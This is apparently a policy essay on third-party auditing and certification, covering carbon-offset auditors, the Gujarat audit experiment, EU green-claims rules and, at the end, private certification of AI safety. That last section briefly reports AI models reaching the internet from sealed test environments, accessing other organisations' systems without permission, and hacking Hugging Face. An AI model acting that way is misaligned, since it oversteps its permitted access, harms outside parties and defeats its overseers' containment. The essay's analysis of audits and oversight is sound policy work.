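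The council was willing to reject a large part of the market. Its decision on renewable energy fits the research on Indian wind farms, and its approval of landfill gas fits the European Commission's 2016 study, which rated those projects well.

The forest decision was much more controversial, and technical experts left the council over its choice of methods. Both sides had reasonable arguments, because VM0048 improves on the old methods but still relies on forecasts. Waiting for proof would leave forest projects without money for years, but approving them early risks putting the council's mark on another surplus. Because the mark is a yes or no, buyers can't see which approvals were close or which experts disagreed.

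### How far credit ratings agree

Private ratings give buyers more detail. Companies such as BeZero Carbon and Sylvera grade individual projects, usually with letters like those used for bonds. They earn most of their money from buyers and investors, so they have less reason than a project's auditor to please the developer. They can also downgrade a project years after an auditor approved it.

But the grades often conflict. BeZero rated Kariba highly, for example, while Sylvera thought its benefits were greatly overstated. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, compared several rating companies in *Rating the Raters* (2023) and found that they could grade the same project very differently.

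Some disagreement is useful because it warns buyers that the evidence is uncertain. Bond raters agree much more closely, partly because they eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, whereas carbon raters never learn what would have happened without the project. Carbon ratings resemble ratings of companies' environmental and social performance in this respect. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six raters of that kind in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. They traced more than half of the disagreement to raters measuring the same quality in different ways.

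Conflicting grades also bring back the problem of sellers shopping around for the best rating. Suppose a project deserves 50 points out of 100, and three raters give it 30, 50 and 70. A seller who can choose which rating to advertise will show the 70, so buyers see an inflated score even though no rater was biased. Buyers can avoid this by looking up every rating, but they have to pay for access to most of them.

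### Whether better labels can rescue offsets

Joseph Romm, Stephen Lezak and Amna Alshamsi think this kind of repair won't work. Their review of some 25 years of research, *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (2025), attributes the failures to deep flaws in the system rather than to a few bad projects. They say the most widely used offset programs still greatly overstate their climate benefit, often by a factor of five to ten or more. They consider many of the problems intractable, including additionality, leakage, permanence and the incentive to game the rules.

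Their case rests partly on how often reform has failed. The Clean Development Mechanism, Verra and California each tried different safeguards, and each still issued many surplus credits. A stricter rule can remove one way of exaggerating, but developers can then look for another.

The council and many of the scientists who exposed the surplus are more hopeful. Comparing each project with similar forests over the same years, as Swinfield's team proposes, would remove much of the error in baselines. But it wouldn't guarantee that a forest survives the century, and leakage would still be hard to measure.

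"Intractable" also seems too strong for some smaller types of project. A company that destroys old refrigerant usually has no reason to do so except the credits, and the destroyed gas can't return to the air as a forest's carbon does in a fire. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air and store it underground also have a simple baseline, because hardly anyone would pay for them without climate money or a subsidy. Romm and his co-authors see more promise in durable carbon removal too. But such credits are scarce and often expensive, so a market limited to them would be very different from the one that sold cheap forest credits to airlines and carmakers. For the project types that dominated that market, the evidence so far mostly supports Romm and his co-authors.

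### The European Union's new rules

Since September 27, 2026, an EU law has barred companies from using offsets as the basis for telling consumers that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact, however good the credits are. Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that an airline can no longer advertise a carbon-neutral flight on this basis. Volkswagen's use of Kariba credits to call its vans carbon neutral would now be illegal even if every credit had been sound.

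Companies can still tell customers that they fund offset projects, as long as they don't present this as compensation for their own emissions, according to Lewis Silkin's *Are you ready to empower consumers for the green transition* (2026). This distinction is sensible because a court can check "we paid to protect a forest in Peru" against receipts, whereas "this flight is carbon neutral" depends on what would have happened without the project.

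The same law, the European Commission's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition, also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they rest on a certification scheme in which an independent third party oversees compliance. A company can no longer simply print a green leaf of its own design on the box. The law also bans vague words such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised, excellent environmental performance.

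These rules should remove many of the labels that had no verification, but they do less about labels with weak standards. A scheme can still legally publish an easy standard and have an outside firm honestly check that companies meet it. The firm must be independent of the companies it checks, but they may still pay it.

The Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023 as the second half of the plan, would have gone further. An accredited verifier would have had to check companies' environmental claims before publication. New private labels would have needed official approval and had to show higher environmental ambition than existing ones (European Commission, 2023). This would have prevented an industry from setting up an easier rival to a strict label, which is the harmful case in Fischer and Lyon's model. It would also have blocked modest labels that might have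 attracted producers with no label.

The European Parliament and the national governments both supported versions of the proposal in 2024, but their negotiations stalled, partly over whether very small firms should have to comply. On June 18, 2025, the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal, objecting to "overly complex" procedures, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025). Two days later the Commission said it intended to, and the governments cancelled the next round of talks. Within the week, Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, said the Commission had not officially withdrawn anything. Denmark then tried to revive the talks while it chaired the governments' meetings, according to Linklaters' *EU sustainability initiatives in the Commission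 2026 work programme*.

The uncertainty lasted until November 4, 2026, when the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its plans for 2027. WKÖ (2026), the Austrian Economic Chamber, welcomed the decision. It argued that some claims would have required a full life-cycle analysis of the product, and that companies would have had to pay for the verifier and wait for approval. In its view, many companies would have stopped making environmental claims or taken products off the shelves.

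The directive would have reduced unsupported claims, but its cost would have fallen hardest on small producers, including those whose claims were true. Without it, authorities will mostly have to challenge false claims after companies have published them. Energy Star relied on the same approach in 2010. Complaints from rivals caught some false figures, but nobody had examined the alarm clock before it was certified.

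## Auditors chosen and paid by the party they check

Carbon developers, forest companies and fisheries all choose and pay the firms that check them. Many of those firms approved claims that turned out to be wrong, but this doesn't prove that being paid by the client made them lenient. A strict auditor who applied Verra's early forest methods would also have approved too many credits. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers have to change who hires the auditor at some sites but not at others. Four economists did this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

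### How factories bought audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections didn't seem to be working. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how each factory hired a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

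The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, and could cut off water and electricity to a factory that didn't submit an audit report.

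Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about US$480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Auditors and factory owners said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At these prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator assumed the reports were inaccurate and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but they lost.

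### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
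| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at an average of 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They never worked as auditors for factories of this size, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. They typically arrived unannounced about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

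In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost of the audits.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

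### What happened to false reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but re-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported that 73 percent of factories were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the re-checks found only 19 percent in that range. An auditor who makes up a reading without measuring anything can put it just under the limit, so that the factory passes and the reading doesn't look suspiciously low.

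The pattern was similar for other pollutants. The table below follows from the researchers' estimates for eight air and water pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Re-checks | Auditors' reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports, but auditors still placed too many soot and dust readings just under the limit.

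In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory under the new system than at one under the old system. So even if the lottery brought in more honest auditors, that doesn't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of dirty wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams a litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group increase the estimate, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reasons not to cap them, since those factories had a record of violations.

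The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many were probably still over the limit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

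### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks as one package. Testing each separately would have taken far more factories than the two regions had. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

Two comparisons give some clues about individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, although it had been falling. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately if someone had recently re-checked one of their clients there. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so something else could have caused the changes.

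The reforms probably also depend on one another. Auditors who get a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing more careful work. If factories still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency can still win auditors business, even with some re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work has a reason to skip it. A carbon standard that adopted only one of these reforms might therefore gain very little.

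Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and that two years may be too short to see whether auditors learn to collude with the people who re-check their work. Leniency would also be harder to detect in carbon auditing, because a second visit can reveal a false pollution reading but not an inflated baseline.

### Who audited 95 over-credited projects

For their 2025 report, *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility*, Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice farming and cookstoves. Verra or other researchers had already identified all 95 as seriously over-credited.

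REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reports that the 95 projects had gone through 305 audits, and that 21 of the 33 auditors approved by Verra had done at least one of them. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that Verra's own staff had also reviewed the audits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites the study as evidence of "extensive audit failure" and argues that financial ties between the market's participants make the failure worse.

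Giles and Coglianese blame both economic incentives and self-serving bias. Auditors compete for developers' business and know that a developer is unlikely to rehire a firm that rejects many of its credits. Self-serving bias is an unconscious tendency to read evidence in favour of one's own side. On the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, they described experiments in which auditors imagined working for the seller in an invented deal. The auditors' conclusions shifted in the seller's favour even though no money changed hands. Other researchers asked auditors to explain their reasoning to a small panel, expecting this to make them more careful, but it made the bias worse.

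This kind of bias can have the most effect where the work depends on judgement. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Even small errors can compound. Suppose a cookstove project's credits are calculated by multiplying four numbers: how many stoves are in use, how much wood each one saves, how much of that wood wouldn't have grown back, and how much carbon each tonne of wood releases. If the auditor accepts a figure 10 percent too high for each, which may still look reasonable, the project gets 46 percent too many credits (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.46).

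The Gujarat experiment supports the economic argument much better than the psychological one, because auditors who reported measurements they had never taken presumably knew they were doing so. The evidence for unconscious bias comes largely from experiments with little at stake. These suggest that the bias exists, but they don't measure how many carbon credits it accounts for.

### Verra's reply

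Verra called the study unfair, mainly because of how Giles and Coglianese chose the projects. They picked 95 of 2,485 registered projects because other people's research and news articles had already shown that these had too many credits. Verra says those sources didn't identify auditing as the main problem. Verra attributes the surplus cookstove credits to alleged fraud by a developer, and says it has replaced the old forest methods.

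By Verra's count, four auditors validated most of the flawed projects, which make up less than 4 percent of the projects in its program. That would point to a few poor auditors rather than a fault in the whole system.

Verra also defended having developers pay for audits. It said that in finance, food safety and other industries, the party that wants a certificate normally pays, and asked, "Who else would?" It argued that projects vary too much for a standard fee, so developers and auditors have to negotiate fees. In its view, oversight keeps auditors independent. Auditors need accreditation, and Verra's staff review every audit and often reject credits or reduce their number. Since 2024, Verra has scored auditors on consistency, accuracy and compliance with its standards, and those with low scores must improve or risk suspension.

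Verra said that critics misunderstand the auditor's job, which is to check whether a project followed rules that are themselves supposed to deal with uncertainty about additionality and permanence. The auditors' trade association, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, likewise said that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator".

Giles and Coglianese answered that the reasons for the surplus don't matter to their argument. Developers had made mistakes, followed weak methods or possibly committed fraud, and auditors had approved the credits each time. Verra, they noted, hadn't denied that developer-paid auditors have a conflict of interest. They added that Verra has one too, because its fees rise with the number of credits claimed. They also quoted the market's promotional claims, including one that auditors "ensure that a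 project's climate impacts are real". If auditors only check whether projects follow the rules, buyers shouldn't be told that an audit guarantees a real tonne of carbon savings.

### What the sample can show

The paper examined whether one or two bad auditors had approved all 95 projects, and they clearly had not. It does not claim that the projects were typical.

The figure of 21 auditors doesn't show much more than that. If 33 auditors had shared 305 audits evenly, each would have done about nine, so most auditors would have appeared on the list whether or not they were lenient. The study also has no comparison group of projects whose auditors were independent of the developer.

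Verra's figure of four auditors is compatible with the other count, since four firms could have validated 55 of the projects and 17 others the remaining 40. But it has a similar weakness, because we can't tell whether those four are unusually careless without knowing how many sound projects they approved. If they do most of the auditing, as a few firms did in the Clean Development Mechanism, they would have approved the most bad projects even if they were no worse than their competitors. Verra didn't say in its reply how much of its auditing the four did. The 4 percent doesn't help either, because it mostly reflects how many projects Giles and Coglianese chose to look at.

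Verra's best point is that an unbiased auditor of a forest project could approve too many credits just by following the method. This may have happened at Kariba. Changing the method probably matters more for these projects than changing who pays the auditor. Still, the old methods gave developers choices, and a more sceptical auditor might have challenged some of those choices.

Its argument that clients pay in most industries is weaker. Duflo and colleagues agree that the practice is nearly universal, but consider it a problem in all those industries. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of a company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose. Payment by the client does less harm, though, where a rival or a regulator can easily repeat the test,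 as with an Energy Star refrigerator.

The combined evidence makes it likely that auditors paid by developers are more lenient than independent ones would be, but it doesn't show how many of the surplus credits result from that leniency.

### Alleged fraud at C-Quest Capital

One of the cases Verra's defence relies on is now in the criminal courts. C-Quest Capital, a large carbon developer based in Washington, D.C., installed efficient cookstoves in rural Africa and Southeast Asia. In June 2024 it disclosed allegations of criminal misconduct by its former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, including fraud that led to over-crediting.

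Federal prosecutors charged Newcombe and another former executive, Tridip Goswami, that October. They allege that the company falsified data from surveys of its stoves so that the projects would earn more credits, and that the scheme brought it carbon credits worth tens of millions of dollars and an investment of over US$100 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*).

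The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued Newcombe on the same day. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) covers his conduct from 2019 to about December 2023. In a press release, CFTC (2024) announced that it had also settled charges against the company and its former chief operating officer, and described these as its first fraud cases over voluntary carbon credits.

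No court has yet decided whether the allegations against Newcombe and Goswami are true, as far as the public record shows. A judge delayed the trial in December 2024 (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024) and in August 2025 declined a government request to move faster (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* still listed the case as "Indictment unsealed" in May 2026, although such databases can be out of date.

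C-Quest's buyers have fared better than Kariba's in one respect, because 5,004,915 C-Quest credits have been cancelled. C-Quest reported the problem itself, whereas Kariba's owner left Verra's program before the review was finished.

Newcombe had also served on Verra's board. A developer on a standard-setter's board has a conflict of interest, even if he never takes advantage of it, because he can influence the rules and oversight that apply to developers. Newcombe's seat doesn't show that Verra favoured C-Quest.

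### What an auditor could have caught

If the prosecutors are right, C-Quest's auditors may have approved figures that someone had falsified before they saw them. An honest auditor can make that mistake, so Verra is right that the case isn't evidence of bias. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't have solved the problem if those auditors only read the developer's survey.

Visiting households could have helped. Suppose a developer claims that 95 percent of its stoves are in use, but the true figure is 60 percent. An auditor who visits 30 households chosen at random would, on average, find 18 stoves in use. The chance of finding 28 or more, which would fit the developer's claim, is less than one in 10,000. A small sample can therefore expose a large lie, provided that the developer can't choose the households or warn them. Visits would work less well against a modest exaggeration, or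 if people told the auditor what they thought the auditor wanted to hear.

The rice projects are a clearer case of auditors doing poor work. Rice farmers can reduce methane emissions by draining their flooded fields for part of the season, and developers can earn credits for this. Verra says it had concerns about some auditors' performance, and it suspended four that had worked on 37 rice projects.

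Verra presents the suspensions as proof that its oversight is rigorous. They do show that an auditor can lose business for carelessness, which is evidence against the claim that leniency is always profitable. But the auditors had already finished their work on 37 projects before the suspensions. If all 37 are among the 95 projects in the study, they make up more than a third of it, which may partly explain why so few auditors account for most of the flawed validations.

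Verra hasn't treated every failure this way. Giles said on the podcast that four auditors had approved Kariba and that all of them were still auditing. Letting them continue may be fair if they followed the method correctly, but it means an auditor can approve millions of surplus credits and stay in business.

### Letting someone else choose the auditor

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer assign and pay the auditor. Developers could still cover the cost by paying into a central fund, which answers Verra's question about who else would pay.

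Verra's objection that projects vary too much for a standard fee is more serious. Gujarat's flat rate worked partly because most of the factories made textiles and needed similar tests. A carbon program could instead set fees by project type and size, or have auditors bid for the work without letting the developer pick the winner. Some auditors would also need time to learn about a complicated project. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year in such cases.

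Someone also has to assign the auditors. Verra would be the obvious choice, but its own conflict of interest might lead it to favour auditors who cause less trouble. Choosing at random from all qualified auditors would limit this, but the pool might often be small, because there are few approved auditors and each works only in certain sectors.

### Re-checks and what they can reach

Verra's staff already review audits, but they mostly check documents. In Gujarat, someone went back to the factory and measured again. How far a carbon program could copy this depends on what the auditor approved.

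| What the auditor approved | Whether someone can check it again |
|---|---|
| Carbon in the trees | Yes, by measuring sample plots |
| Stoves in use | Mostly, by visiting random households |
| Forest lost inside the project | Mostly, with satellite images |
| What would have happened without the project | No, but they can make a separate estimate |

Much of the surplus in forest projects arose in the last row. A second auditor could disagree with the first about a baseline, but neither could prove the other wrong. It is probably better to take the choice of baseline away from both the developer and the auditor, as Verra's new forest method tries to do.

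Publishing the results of re-checks would let buyers see which auditors are reliable. Duflo and her colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But as long as developers choose their own auditors, some could use the published results to find a lenient one.

### Liability and licensing

Enriques and colleagues argue that reputation is a weak check on "green gatekeepers". If they are right, the case is stronger for legal remedies, such as making auditors liable for their mistakes or requiring them to hold a licence that a regulator can revoke.

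The less often audits are re-checked, the larger an auditor's liability must be to deter false approvals. Suppose that approving a false claim is worth US$10,000 to an auditor in future business, and that a re-check would always expose it. If the chance of a re-check is 20 percent, the penalty must exceed US$50,000 to make a false approval unprofitable on average. If the chance is 2 percent, the penalty must exceed US$500,000, which a small audit firm may be unable to pay. Auditors would then need insurance, which developers would pay for through higher fees.

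Courts would also find it hard to decide when an auditor is at fault. They could fairly hold an auditor responsible for not visiting a site or for ignoring evidence in the files, but not as easily for accepting a forecast that the method allowed. An auditor who feared being sued over every bad forecast might refuse to audit forest projects.

Licensing auditors is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Carbon auditors already need accreditation, so a government licence would mainly add a regulator that earns nothing from credits and has the legal power to ban a firm. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors held official certificates that the regulator could withdraw for false reports. Auditors still kept filing false reports because nobody was checking their readings.

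The reform in Gujarat cost about US$1,300 per factory, including the cost of cutting pollution, and brought benefits of about US$7,300, by the researchers' very rough estimate. Re-checks would cost much more for a carbon project in a remote forest or spread over thousands of rural households, so a carbon program would probably have to re-check fewer than one audit in five and would need heavier penalties to compensate.

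## Private certification of AI safety at the end of 2026

Several AI companies hold a certificate from an outside auditor, and six have promised to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Neither arrangement certifies that a model is safe. Some lawmakers want to license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether a developer is doing enough to prevent harm. Connecticut has passed a law to try this, and a bill in Congress would make IVO verification compulsory for the largest developers.

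### A certificate for managing risk

Some AI companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among them. Two non-governmental organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published the standard in December 2023 through their joint committee on AI.

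The standard requires a company to manage AI risks by assigning responsibility, assessing the risks, documenting its decisions, monitoring performance and responding to problems. An auditor can check most of this from records and interviews. But as Bologa points out, the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will always be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives useful help with a cyberattack in 3 of 100 attempts. The developer records the result, a named manager accepts the risk, and a team watches for misuse after release. This could satisfy an auditor of the management process, but the auditor would not be certifying that 3 in 100 is low enough or that another tester would get the same figure.

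The certificate may also cover only some of what a company does. AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations, so a customer has to check whether the certificate covers the product it wants.

ISO and IEC only write the standard. A company that wants a certificate hires a private certification body, which inspects the company and can award one. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers. Certifiers can seek accreditation, as carbon auditors do. In January 2026, the UK's national accreditation body approved the British Standards Institution as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier can withdraw a certificate if a later audit finds that the company no longer meets the standard.

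The ISO certificate benefits the developer mainly by reassuring corporate customers. A newer European standard could bring a legal benefit too. Europe's standards bodies published it in July 2026, and it sets out how providers of high-risk AI systems should organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act. Like the ISO standard, it deals with how a company organises its work, but it targets specific legal duties, so an ISO certificate can't replace it.

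### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs predates all the bills. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments create a market in which private regulators compete to supervise AI companies. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

In Clark and Hadfield's system, the government sets the results it wants and requires companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. These regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, devise ways to achieve those results, and the government regulates them. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what regulation must achieve.

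They used commercial drones to show how the system might work. In a simple invented version, a government allows at most one collision per 100,000 flights. One private regulator requires its clients to test their software against thousands of simulated hazards. The other lets clients test less but monitors every flight and can ground a drone. Each drone company must sign up with one of them. If the second regulator's clients have three collisions per 100,000 flights, the government can make that regulator tighten its rules or bar it from the market.

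Here the government can count collisions, so it doesn't need to know which method is better. This approach would be much harder to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened. Both regulators' clients would have a perfect record until the first disaster, so the government would have to judge the methods themselves.

Clark and Hadfield knew private regulators could collude with the companies they supervise, or come to serve those companies' interests. They examined two cases in which relying on private firms had gone badly, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They found more encouraging lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in Britain's system of approved regulators for legal services.

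### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed a voluntary version called "private governance", in which developers could seek certification from a government-licensed body. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people whom their products harm. The proposal covers digital products but not robots or self-driving cars, for which Ball expects ordinary liability to work well enough.

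That protection could be valuable. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked the company Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Developers' demand for certificates depends on how much protection from liability they provide. A hypothetical developer that expects a 2 percent chance of losing a US$500 million lawsuit has an expected loss of US$10 million. It should be willing to pay up to US$10 million for a certificate that removes that liability completely, but only up to US$5 million for one that halves the chance of losing. Stronger protection therefore attracts more developers, but it also leaves more injured people without compensation.

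When readers objected that full protection went too far, Ball suggested two ways to soften it. Above a certain level of harm, a court could presume that a certified developer had been careful enough but let the injured party prove otherwise. Or a developer could become liable retroactively if the harm was serious enough for it to lose its certificate. Ball doubted that liability alone would make companies careful about catastrophes. Such a disaster would bankrupt most developers anyway, and companies in other industries have tended to ignore risks of that size.

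Ball relied on two safeguards against lax certifiers. Officials in each participating state would oversee them, and the government could withdraw a certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. If one of a certifier's five clients caused a disaster and the certifier lost its licence, the other four would lose their protection too. Companies would therefore have a good reason to avoid careless certifiers.

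But the same feature makes the penalty hard to use. Officials would have to expose four companies to lawsuits over something a fifth had done. Ball acknowledged that using it would be very expensive for a state and expected it to happen only after quite serious harm. Ball thought this would make certifiers care most about large risks. But it would do less to make them careful about smaller ones.

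### Three states and a federal bill

Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The versions lawmakers have considered differ mainly in whether certification is compulsory and how much legal protection it brings.

| Version | Status | Who approves the verifiers | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
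| California's SB 813 | Failed | The state attorney general | Protection from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law passed in spring 2026 | The consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | Help in court, but not full protection |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July text | In a House committee | The federal government | Compliance with a legal duty |

Under California's bill, which Fathom backed, the approved private body would have set the standards that developers had to meet. A weak standard could therefore have given a developer the same legal protection as a strong one, unless the attorney general refused to accredit the body that set it. Connecticut's more limited protection leaves courts some room to disagree with a verifier. Virginia has not adopted any version of the model but has directed a state commission to study it.

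In all these versions, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which the AI Frontiers essay considers a serious flaw.

The most ambitious version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

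The July text covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into an initial model and a major upgrade. For example, a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to modify it substantially would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

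Only "very large" developers, which exceed further thresholds for revenue and development spending, would need an IVO. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, these developers would undergo ongoing assessments of whether their frameworks, which are their own plans for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks, adequately reduce those risks. The IVOs would report to federal overseers. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

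Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, says the test is whether a framework, "when followed properly", is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. This is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001, because the verifier must judge whether the plan is good enough as well as whether the company has one. But the verifier is still mainly judging a plan. Clark and Hadfield would call this management-based regulation, in which a company assesses its own risks and writes a plan to control them, whereas their drone example depends more on results.

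The word "adequate" gives verifiers a lot of discretion. Suppose a developer plans to test each new model for a week to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. One verifier might accept this, while another might demand a month of testing by outside specialists. Both could say they were applying the law, and the developer could choose the first. The government would have to decide whether the first verifier had done good enough work to keep its licence.

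The July bill also had critics who supported much of its purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that it would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Whistleblowers could be important to a verifier, who might otherwise see only the documents the company chose to provide. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the "strong auditing provisions" but wanted improvements, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

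Trahan has since revised the bill. The version before Congress in early December would not override stronger state laws and would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revision addresses the main objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, at least for states that choose stricter laws.

### The auditors due by December 31

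On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

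Recent incidents had shown why such controls matter. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor could check some of these controls directly, for example by trying to reach the internet from a test environment that is supposed to be sealed. Another auditor could repeat that test, just as a second laboratory can re-measure a refrigerator's electricity use.

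The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to several at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

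An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls. This could be useful if the auditor helps find gaps early. But the standards are internal, so each company may strongly influence what its own auditor checks. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could make the audits easier to compare.

Each company will hire its own auditor and presumably pay for the audit. The four layers include no central fund, no outside body to assign auditors, and no publication of the findings, although the auditor does report to the board committee. It is also unclear what qualifications an auditor needs, how much access it will have to unreleased models, and whether a company can replace an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet the December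 deadline just by signing a contract with one.

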